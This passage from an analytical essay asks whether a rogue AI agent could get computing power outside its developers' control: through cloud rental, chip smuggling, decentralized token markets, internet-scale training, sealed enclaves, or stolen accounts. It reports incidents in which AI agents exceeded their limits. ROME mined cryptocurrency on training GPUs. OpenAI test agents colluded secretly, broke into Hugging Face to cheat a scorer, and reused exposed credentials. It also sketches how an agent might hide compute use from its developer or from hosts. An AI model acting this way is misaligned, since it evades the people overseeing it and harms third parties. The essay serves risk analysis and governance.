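These rentals show that large providers, including hyperscalers, will serve customers their government distrusts unless the law clearly forbids it. INF Tech's supplier knew that it was dealing with a Chinese company, and both could think the arrangement was legal under the rules as BIS then enforced them. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some such arrangements. A rogue agent's chances of renting from these providers would depend on whether the law, or fear of the consequences, gave them a reason to refuse. The rentals are weak evidence about whether identity checks can expose a disguised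 customer, because these customers do not seem to have disguised themselves.

Smuggling is a better test, since the buyers and their intermediaries have to hide what they are doing. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, which carries considerable uncertainty, that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Epoch AI says the trade continued in 2025. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a US senator's office as saying at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had made deals worth more than $100 million each. According to Eastland, US authorities were investigating a Singapore-based company for suspected export violations in late 2026.

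On this evidence, customer checks can fail on orders of $100 million, far more than a weak agent could afford, so it is hard to maintain that sellers reliably know who is behind a large purchase. If an agent got hold of 100,000 chips, even of mixed quality, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model like R1.

However, Epoch AI does not expect smuggling to supply the millions of chips that China would need to come close to the hyperscalers. Unlike a rogue agent, the buyers also had companies, engineers and buildings ready in a country where US investigators couldn't follow. A cloud provider couldn't shut down an agent that ran on its own smuggled chips, but the agent would need people to install the machines, power them and keep quiet about them, in a place where the authorities didn't notice or didn't mind.

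Known cases also give a distorted picture, because the record leaves out front companies that nobody has caught and salesmen who became suspicious and turned down an order. The cases can show that large-scale evasion is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

Sellers can become stricter when they have more to lose. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia told buyers it would stop selling to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, and warned them of the legal risks if the Remote Access Security Act passes. Nvidia had profited from those sales for years, and it gave the warning when prosecution seemed more likely. An escaped AI that had attacked hospitals or banks would presumably worry sellers more than a Chinese startup did, but before such an attack they would see it as an ordinary paying customer.

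## What decentralized compute markets can supply

An agent with money but no identity documents can skip the large providers and look for sellers who don't ask who it is. Decentralized compute markets, where many independent owners rent out machines for tokens, are an obvious place to start. In the earlier example of an agent with $146 million a month, willing sellers had 2,000 GPUs in total. The best-known token markets actually seem to have thousands.

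### How a job finds a machine

Akash is one of the older markets. As *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* describes it, a customer posts a job on Akash's blockchain and states how much capacity it needs. Owners of idle machines bid for the job in an open auction, and the blockchain records the resulting lease. The customer needs a funded wallet but does not need permission from any company.

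In March 2026, Akash changed how customers pay, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. The network now uses a customer's money to buy and destroy its own token, AKT. It then creates credits denominated in dollars, so customers still see dollar prices. The credits last for the lease, and the machine's owner later exchanges them for AKT.

GPU owners join io.net by installing a program that connects their machines to the network. Yellow's *AI Compute Demand Is Outpacing Supply, And Crypto Networks Are Stepping In* explains that io.net then groups the machines into clusters. Customers can pay in the network's token, IO. But Own Your Mind, a site that reviews such projects, reports that the software matching customers with machines is closed and centrally run. Whoever runs it could presumably turn a customer away, so anonymous agents can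 use io.net only as long as its managers allow it.

A customer who leases a whole machine can check it by running a program on it. Checking is harder when a network pays owners just for making machines available, because they can earn tokens with machines that don't exist. io.net pays suppliers by the hour whether or not anybody uses their GPUs, according to DEXTools' *What Is io.net?* (2026). Wu's *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026) describes how attackers flooded the network with fake devices in 2024.

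### How many chips are on offer

Akash Network claims that it had more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025 and that customers used 60 percent of them on average. According to figures from the research firm Messari, reported by TokenPost, Akash had an average of 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, of which customers used 84. Both numbers had fallen by more than half since the previous quarter. Messari's figures imply that Akash had about 790 GPUs at the end of 2025, with about a quarter of them in use. *Akash Network AKT* (2026) reports that Akash's own data showed 249 GPUs on 23 June 2026, 119 of them active.

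These totals count every GPU equally, so they don't show how many are data center chips. Revenue is another measure of size. Customers spent $253,250 on leases in the first quarter of 2026, enough to rent about 43 H100s for the whole quarter at $2.74 an hour. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) highlights that total spending on Akash since it began has passed $5 million. OpenAI spent that much on cloud computing about every three hours in 2025.

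io.net is bigger but harder to measure. Wu reports that it lists 327,000 registered devices, including the fake ones from 2024, but that only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. That estimate comes from Messari's data for early 2025, and Wu notes that no independent body monitors the gap between claimed and actual capacity. Even if all 7,000 were H100s, io.net and Akash together would have less than 0.04 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that had been sold by the end of 2025.

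That small share could still support many weak agents. At 150 agents per sixteen H100s, 7,000 H100s would run about 65,000 agents. The real number would be lower because many of the devices are less powerful than H100s and other customers are using some of them.

Akash's capacity fell just as chips became scarce elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out. Owners may have left Akash for customers who paid more. If so, an agent that depends on leftover machines will find fewer of them when demand is high.

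Token rewards, however, can lower the price of computing power. Wu estimates that Chutes, the leading service on the Bittensor network, pays suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. An agent that buys computing power there gets it far below cost, at the expense of token holders. The discount might not last, since in December 2025 Bittensor halved the number of new tokens it issues each day.

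Tokens can also attract hardware on a much larger scale. Pearl, a network launched in March 2026, pays hardware owners for calculations that are supposed to double as useful AI work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) puts the network's total computation at 7.7 million GPU-hours a day, equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs running continuously. The paper also found that the calculations passed the network's checks but fell short of being useful AI work.

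Most of these are cheap cards such as the RTX 3060, which typically has 12 GB of memory, so an agent would need 56 of them just to hold DeepSeek-R1. Pearl also made such cards harder to rent, because an agent would have to outbid the miners. On vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, customers were using 57 percent of the cheaper GPUs before Pearl's launch and 94 percent afterwards, and prices rose by 38 percent on average.

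### Where the machines stand

Akash's network is decentralized in how customers find and pay for machines, but much less so in where the machines are. TokenPost notes that its providers have mostly been data center operators. Some people do rent out their home computers, but Akash only began trying out a program for home GPUs in February 2026.

Investigators trying to shut down an agent can find a data center operator through its premises, electricity contract or internet connection, and ask it to end the agent's lease. Akash averaged only 58 active providers in early 2026, so investigators could telephone all of them in a day. A hundred thousand home computers would be much harder to deal with, though they would also be less useful to an agent.

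Bitcoin's specialized chips can't run AI, so they don add to the supply of machines that can. Wu explains that mining companies are instead selling AI companies the use of their buildings, power and cooling. These deals total more than $70 billion, and the customers include Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Part of the largest physical infrastructure that cryptocurrency has paid for is therefore becoming capacity for the large providers that an agent without documents would try to avoid.

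### Running a model on rented machines

Allen and colleagues conclude that these networks are most promising for inference that can wait, such as summarizing meetings or reviewing documents. Messages between machines usually travel over the public internet, and the customer may be far away, so answers take longer. The delay is a problem for a chatbot but not for a report that isn't needed for half an hour. Inference also needs fewer chips working together than training does, and less communication between them.

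Much of an agent's work can also tolerate delays, because no user is waiting for a reply while it searches smart contracts for flaws or plans its next purchase. Akash is already trying to attract people who want to host agents, and in March 2026 it launched a service that sets up agents such as OpenClaw with one click.

The average Akash provider, however, has about six GPUs, and R1 at 8 bits needs sixteen H100s. An agent would have to find a larger provider, split the model across several providers, or use a smaller model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, so it suits this market much better.

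The savings may also be smaller than advertised. Akash claims to be 70 to 85 percent cheaper than Amazon's service, but Allen and colleagues warn that a low price per GPU-hour can be misleading, because slow connections may reduce the number of tokens a customer gets for each dollar. They want networks to publish the bandwidth between machines, which most don't do.

### Why training needs fast links

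Training is harder to spread out because the chips must repeatedly synchronize the model's weights. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on different text. After every batch, each group computes a gradient, which lists a small correction for each weight. The groups average their gradients, apply the result and begin the next batch with identical weights. Chips in a data center update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

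Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if home computers trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way.

1. The model has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits each, sending and receiving the corrections takes about eight days on a connection of 60 megabits a second.
2. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 235,000 batches.
3. The exchanges alone would therefore take about 5,000 years.

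DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then calculates the total change in its weights. The participants average these changes and apply the average to the shared model, from which they all start again. In the published tests, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. That would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Rounding each number they exchange from 32 bits to 4 would reduce the time further, to about fifteen months.

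Participants can also send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later rounds. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 corrections from each. Each correction takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, which makes each exchange 146 times smaller.

Using these methods with eight participants instead of one reduces quality as much as giving up a third of the computing power would. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to get the same result. DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. Pluralis Research, a startup, avoids this by splitting the model among participants, and has trained models of about 8 billion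 parameters that way.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 places. The startup Nous Research followed with the larger Consilience. Both runs accepted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of that name on a network open to anyone with suitable hardware. Participants joined through Bittensor's blockchain and could earn rewards. Allen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, knew of no larger model trained on such a network.

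At six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for Grok 4. The table also lists scores that Lidin and colleagues measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Random guessing would give a score of about 25 percent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Grok 4's compute is larger by | MMLU score |
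|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (trained centrally) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 600 times | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B's developers report that it matches Llama 2, which shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model. But Meta had released Llama 2, which it trained in the ordinary way, more than two years earlier, in July 2023. In the same developers' comparisons, Consilience did no better than guessing, although the version tested came from a project that was still under way.

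Open participation requires a way to reject bad work. A program called a validator tests a sample of contributions by applying each to the model and measuring whether the model gets better at predicting text. It also checks whether a contribution helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. On average, about 24 participants submitted work in each round, and the system used contributions from about 17.

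An agent could in principle use the same methods to train a model on strangers' hardware, but it would have to do so in public because every participant holds a copy of the model. Covenant-72B's training also depended on Cloudflare, which stored the updates that participants exchanged and could have closed their accounts. Another storage company could have replaced Cloudflare, but the run would have stopped in the meantime.

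Training Covenant-72B also took more than spare home computers. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, and a machine with eight B200s can draw more than 10 kilowatts, so it normally sits in a data center. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. With the compression settings they give, one participant's update is about 2 GB. Downloading 19 of these at that speed would take about ten minutes, so the real connections were probably several times faster.

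### What it costs

Allen and colleagues complain that projects like these, while showing that decentralized training is possible, typically don't publish its total cost. They add that Covenant-72B's report leaves open how efficient the model's training was compared with training in a single data center.

The run's settings allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity it used. With 17 contributors, each round covered about 200 million tokens and took 21 minutes, so 1.1 trillion tokens took about 80 days. Twenty-four active participants with eight B200s each would have used about 380,000 B200-hours in that time. A well-run cluster could have done the same number of operations in about 330,000 H100-hours, for about $900,000 at $2.74 per H100-hour. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, the decentralized run occupied roughly two and a half times as much computing capacity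 as the cluster would have.

An agent with no other way to train a model might accept that. But at Covenant-72B's pace, performing the operations used to train Grok 4 would take about 230 years.

### How far training over the internet could grow

Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI expects methods like SparseLoCo to keep bandwidth from being the obstacle, but assembling enough chips is a harder problem.

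Epoch AI uses two precedents to judge how many chips a decentralized network could attract. At its peak, Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power to train a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days, using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Bitcoin's mining network has about $30 billion of infrastructure, and the same money could build a site able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

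The upper end of that range depends on the Bitcoin comparison, which shows that tokens can pay for an enormous amount of hardware. But Bitcoin miners were earning a currency that many people wanted, and their machines hardly needed to communicate. A training network would have to offer equally attractive rewards while competing for chips with companies that can pay in cash.

Better methods for distributed training also help companies with large data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a single training run could be spread over a dozen large sites thousands of kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that hyperscalers will use low-communication methods across their own data centers, while community projects use them over the internet.

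A weak agent may gain more from improving an existing model by reinforcement learning, because separate machines can generate the model's attempts at problems with little communication. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, using more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the model, so most of the work was inference suited to scattered machines.

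### Programs their hosts can't read

Own Your Mind points out that Akash providers could in theory inspect what a customer is running, and so might discover that the customer is a rogue agent. An agent can prevent this by running in a trusted execution environment, which stops the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. The machine's chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, so outsiders can verify the program before sending it money or secrets.

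Marino and Juels describe a partnership that already lets developers run agents built with ElizaOS, a toolkit for cryptocurrency agents, on Oasis, a blockchain network made up of such environments. They warn that it may be impossible, even in principle, to identify or disable a decentralized agent.

That claim is plausible for identifying an agent but too strong for disabling one, since the machine's owner can still switch the machine off. The agent then keeps running only if another machine has a copy of its encrypted data and can take over.

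Hiding the agent's language model is harder than hiding a small program. io.net offers confidential computing on H100s and newer chips, according to *Own Your Mind*. According to Simplify's company profile *Akash Network*, Akash offers sealed environments but is still developing attestation tools, and links between H100s are not encrypted. A model that fits on one H100 can therefore run sealed, but a model spread over sixteen exposes some of its data as it moves between chips.

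Premise 3 is that owners can find out whom they serve and cut them off. The first part largely fails on an open token market, because an owner may see only a wallet address and a program it can't read. Owners can still cut off any customer on their own machines, but this is of little use if they can't tell the agent from other customers. They would have to wait for someone to tip them off or refuse all programs from strangers that they can't read.

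Investigators could warn Akash providers about an agent despite the market's anonymity, because its blockchain records both orders and leases. If they knew the agent's wallet, they could see which providers it was renting from and ask all of them to end their leases on the same day. Providers could also protect themselves by running only sealed programs that attestation shows are on an approved list. Some providers would not bother, so an agent could still rent a single machine, but renting thousands would require most of the market to skip this check.

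## Compute obtained without paying for it

The formula for attainable compute counts only the computing power that an agent buys. Both positions in the dispute also assume that the agent is a buyer, since they disagree about whether sellers will serve an agent that has money. But some agents use computing power that somebody else pays for. An agent may already be running in a large data center, or it may take over other people's machines or accounts, and in either case it doesn't need a wallet to get hardware.

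### ROME

ROME is an open-source agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained to do programming tasks. According to its training report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the model practiced by running code in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything else. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

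The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside hacker. When the violations recurred over several training runs, it compared the alert times with its records of the model's activity and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The team concluded that the model had diverted GPUs from training to mining and, in one case, had opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside computer. The model's tasks did not include or require these actions.

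This is the developers' own account, and it omits the number of GPUs, the amount mined and the owner of the wallet that would have received the coins. The team regards the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the model was pursuing money for any purpose.

Still, if the account is accurate, ROME got data center GPUs without paying for them. It also faced no identity check, because its developers were already Alibaba Cloud customers.

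An agent that mines turns computing power into cryptocurrency, which it could then spend on machines elsewhere. The exchange rate is probably poor, because if mining on a rented GPU earned more than the rent, people would rent GPUs to mine until rents rose, as happened to some extent with Pearl. To rent sixteen H100s outside, an agent would have to keep roughly sixteen or more mining inside without anyone noticing.

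The provider detected ROME's mining, which supports the view that large providers can detect misuse. However, its firewall detected unusual network traffic, not unusual use of the GPUs. Mining software has to communicate with outside computers, which can give it away. A model that used the same GPUs to run extra copies of itself might not have set off the firewall, since running a model is part of what training servers are for. The developers, not the provider, identified ROME as the source, using records that only they had.

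### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat, not to obtain computing power.

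The agents used outside machines, including one that belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. OpenAI's technical report describes this machine as a relay and a launchpad, through which the agents sent commands and data. Hugging Face's timeline, which Willison quotes, calls it a base for controlling the operation. Modal says that the agents ran code only inside that customer's application and did not compromise the platform. The agents also ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. These accounts give no sign that any outside machine ran a model, and the models appear to have stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout.

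At 150 agents per sixteen H100s, 700 agents running on R1 would need about 75 chips, which would cost about $4,900 a day to rent. OpenAI's models are probably more expensive to run. METR's team used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in six days, largely to have a model analyze the agents' records. OpenAI was paying for the test, so the agents never had to raise this money.

The agents were also limited by their dependence on OpenAI, because they had no hardware of their own on which to continue if their runs ended. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. The agents that stopped included all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

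However, on 19 July, after the earlier agents had stopped running, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material they had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to internal software. An agent may therefore not need to keep running for its project to continue. The developer supplies the project with hardware as long as it keeps starting new agents that can find their predecessors' notes.

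OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening on its own machines. Around 26 May, during earlier training runs, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

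Shutting the agents down was much easier. OpenAI began blocking the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and inference for the model mainly responsible. It did not need a court order or another company's cooperation. Identification, the weak part of premise 3, was not a problem because the agents were OpenAI's own, although OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing.

### Hidden copies inside a developer

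The Hugging Face agents misused runs that OpenAI had started. An agent could go further and start runs without its developer's knowledge. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment, and responders shut down six containers (isolated environments for running programs) that models had created. OpenAI does not present this as an attempt to run hidden copies of a model, but an agent with that much control might be able to start its own programs at the company's expense.

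Suppose an agent secretly diverted a thousandth of the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimate, that would be 1,740 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $3.5 million a month to rent and could run about 16,000 agents on R1. That many H100s would be close to the lower estimate of active devices on all of io.net. If the agent kept diverting a thousandth, its compute would grow whenever OpenAI bought more chips. It would also be close to the weights of OpenAI's best models, which it could not get from a rental market.

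It is hard to know whether OpenAI would notice an AI using a thousandth of its chips without permission. Developers have a strong reason to track scarce and expensive hardware, and an unexplained job might draw attention by delaying a researcher's experiment. But developers also run many experiments without knowing in advance exactly how much compute each will need. If they leave agents to schedule and monitor these experiments, the agents could help hide an unauthorized job among them.

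The drawback for the agent is that one company could shut down all its copies at once. A network of machines rented from a hundred owners is less powerful, but no single owner could shut it all down.

### Taking over machines and accounts

An agent outside a large data center can also steal computing power. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on their own network. It ran open-weight models on the machines it took over, so it gained hardware as it spread. Such a worm is limited by the hardware it finds. Few office computers have enough memory even for gpt-oss-120b, so a worm in an ordinary office would have to rely on much smaller models or find one of the few machines with a powerful GPU.

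Another method is to use a hosted model through somebody else's account with stolen or exposed credentials, which leaves the account's owner with the bill. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in 2024. Sysdig reports that one victim lost $30,000 in three hours. Its better-known figure, more than $100,000 a day, is an estimate of what a victim could lose if nobody intervened. Google has since described a group that quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

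At October 2026 prices, $30,000 would rent sixteen H100s for about four weeks, and $100,000 for about three months. Both comparisons probably overstate how much hardware the thieves used, because the price of a hosted model normally includes the provider's other costs and its profit.

Some people leave their models open to anyone on the internet, so a thief doesn't always need credentials. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own hardware. It is hard to infer total capacity from this count, because Ollama also runs on ordinary computers that can handle only small models.

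Stolen access can provide computing power without an identity check, as permissionless money is supposed to do. It may also give an agent the use of a frontier model, whereas an agent that rents chips can run only models whose weights it has. But the frontier model still runs in a large data center, and its provider can cancel the stolen account. The infrastructure-dependence argument therefore applies to the thief much as it does to a paying customer.

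### Criminals with agents and agents on their own

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models and uses them to run itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent then uses those models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

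Criminals built this agent and chose its goals, although it looks like the kind of self-sustaining agent that Qu and colleagues describe. In Symantec's words, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work." The agent has a good deal of what Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy, but it had not escaped from anyone, even though Fadilpašić (2026) calls it "rogue" in the headline *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

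Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The decoy recorded the agent's instructions without carrying them out, so the evidence shows what the agent's makers intended but not how many models it had hijacked or how much it had earned.

Other criminals have used exposed models in similar ways. Zenity Labs detected three operators doing so between March and May 2026, and in June Sysdig observed another whose automated hacking tool relied on an exposed model. Microsoft reported in August that intruders on companies' AI systems wanted credentials and computing power they could turn into money, in one case by installing mining software.

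Agents have also taken credentials without a criminal directing them. Fortune reports that the OpenAI agents in the July incident used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four outside services. In September, Fortune reported that a researcher had found agents searching the web for exposed API keys and reusing them. Like the OpenAI model that took test tokens from someone else's wallet, the agents in the July incident were trying to complete an assigned task. An agent that can find and use such keys could presumably use one that gives access to a hosted model. But there is no evidence in any of these cases that an agent acting alone used stolen access to keep itself running.

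### How long stolen access lasts

Large thefts of hosted models tend to be short because they produce large bills. A company that normally spends $5,000 a month on AI will probably notice a charge of $10,000 an hour. One thief in Google's report kept creating and deleting accounts to get around usage limits, while checking the victim's billing page to track the losses.

Small thefts can last much longer. Sysdig reports that a criminal group called RUBYCARP used victims' computing resources for a decade. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b costs $34 a month, which a large company might never notice. A thousand such agents could each run on a different account, at a total cost of $34,000 a month.

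AI systems that hijacked exposed models would face competition from other thieves. Techzine reports that decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Attacks on decoys don't measure losses, but they suggest that an exposed model soon attracts several thieves. Each thief slows the model for the others and makes its owner more likely to notice.

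Paying for computing power has an advantage over stealing it, because a host that receives its rent on time has little reason to investigate, while the victim of a theft has a strong reason to stop it. Permissionless money may be most useful to a weak agent for keeping hardware that it could otherwise hold only briefly. The agent could also use the money to buy stolen access, which TechRadar reports some criminals specialize in reselling.

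### Whether strong agents need money

The strongest agents probably have the least use for permissionless money, at least while they stay in large data centers. They run there because developers keep the best weights there, along with enough chips to run them at scale. An agent that left would have to rent hardware to replace what it had used for free, and it would probably get less. In the example above, replacing a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would require renting 1,740 H100s, which would cost $3.5 million a month, and finding sellers willing to rent them to the agent.

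A strong agent could still use money as insurance. An agent that expected its developer to discover it might want a copy elsewhere, and cryptocurrency could pay for chips to run that copy or pay a person to rent them. The copy could be much less dangerous than the original even with the same weights, because it would have far fewer chips for running more copies or training a successor.

Cryptocurrency therefore does little to weaken the infrastructure-dependence argument for the most capable agents. Unnoticed misuse inside the data center is a bigger problem for the argument, because an agent there doesn't need to bypass the owner's control of the hardware, only to keep the owner from realizing how it is using the hardware.

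## Whether it matters that weak agents are helped

Even if cryptocurrency helps only weak agents, defenders of the infrastructure-dependence argument can't assume it is harmless, because "weak" means less capable than the best systems of the time, and those systems keep improving. An agent running on sixteen rented chips in 2027 will be weak by that year's standards but may still be more capable than any AI system that existed in 2025.

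### How far open-weight models trail

A weak agent is usually about as capable as the best open-weight model that fits on its chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for overall capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

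In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, but nearly seven on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and doesn't use them to predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

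Newer estimates suggest both longer and shorter lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the overall lag might grow to nine months. But HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI* describes an analysis by the engineer Sebastian Raschka that found lags of roughly two to six months, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind.

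The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. Raschka measures it on the day a developer releases the weights, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but by then its lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also uses an old, fixed version of a popular index so that scores stay comparable over time. On the current version, which has tests that are harder for Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading closed model scores 65. All of these estimates still put the lag at less than a year.

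Models that fit on a single consumer chip trail by more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that they match the frontier within a year. Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits and fit on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The version Alibaba hosts scores 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scores 147.3.

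The same scores show how quickly hardware needs can fall. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the model that needs sixteen H100s at 8 bits, scores 142.2. Nine months later, a model small enough to run on one gaming card scored about as high or higher. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and benchmarks may overstate small models' abilities, since developers can train for them. Even so, an agent that could afford only a gaming card in early 2026 could run a model roughly as capable as one that had required two data center machines the year before.

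### Harm at a fixed level of ability

Being months behind the best AI stops an agent only from doing harm that requires being ahead of everyone else, such as outwitting a government with a better model. Breaking into a badly maintained computer takes a certain amount of skill, however skilled others are. Once a downloadable model has that skill, every agent that can run the model can have it too.

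Software exploits are a recent example. An exploit uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner didn't intend. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, has a similar ability. In their tests on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

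Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the testing company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's thirteen multistage attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

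The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has some of this ability and needs half the hardware R1 does. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it fits on eight H100s at 8 bits. Kumari reports that it combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. An agent running such a model could do serious damage without taking over the internet. For example, it might need only one rented machine to lock a hospital's files for ransom.

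The usual reply is that defenders have better models and get them sooner. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, in an evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined. If defenders repair software this fast, the threshold of harm rises, because the same model can do less with the flaws that remain.

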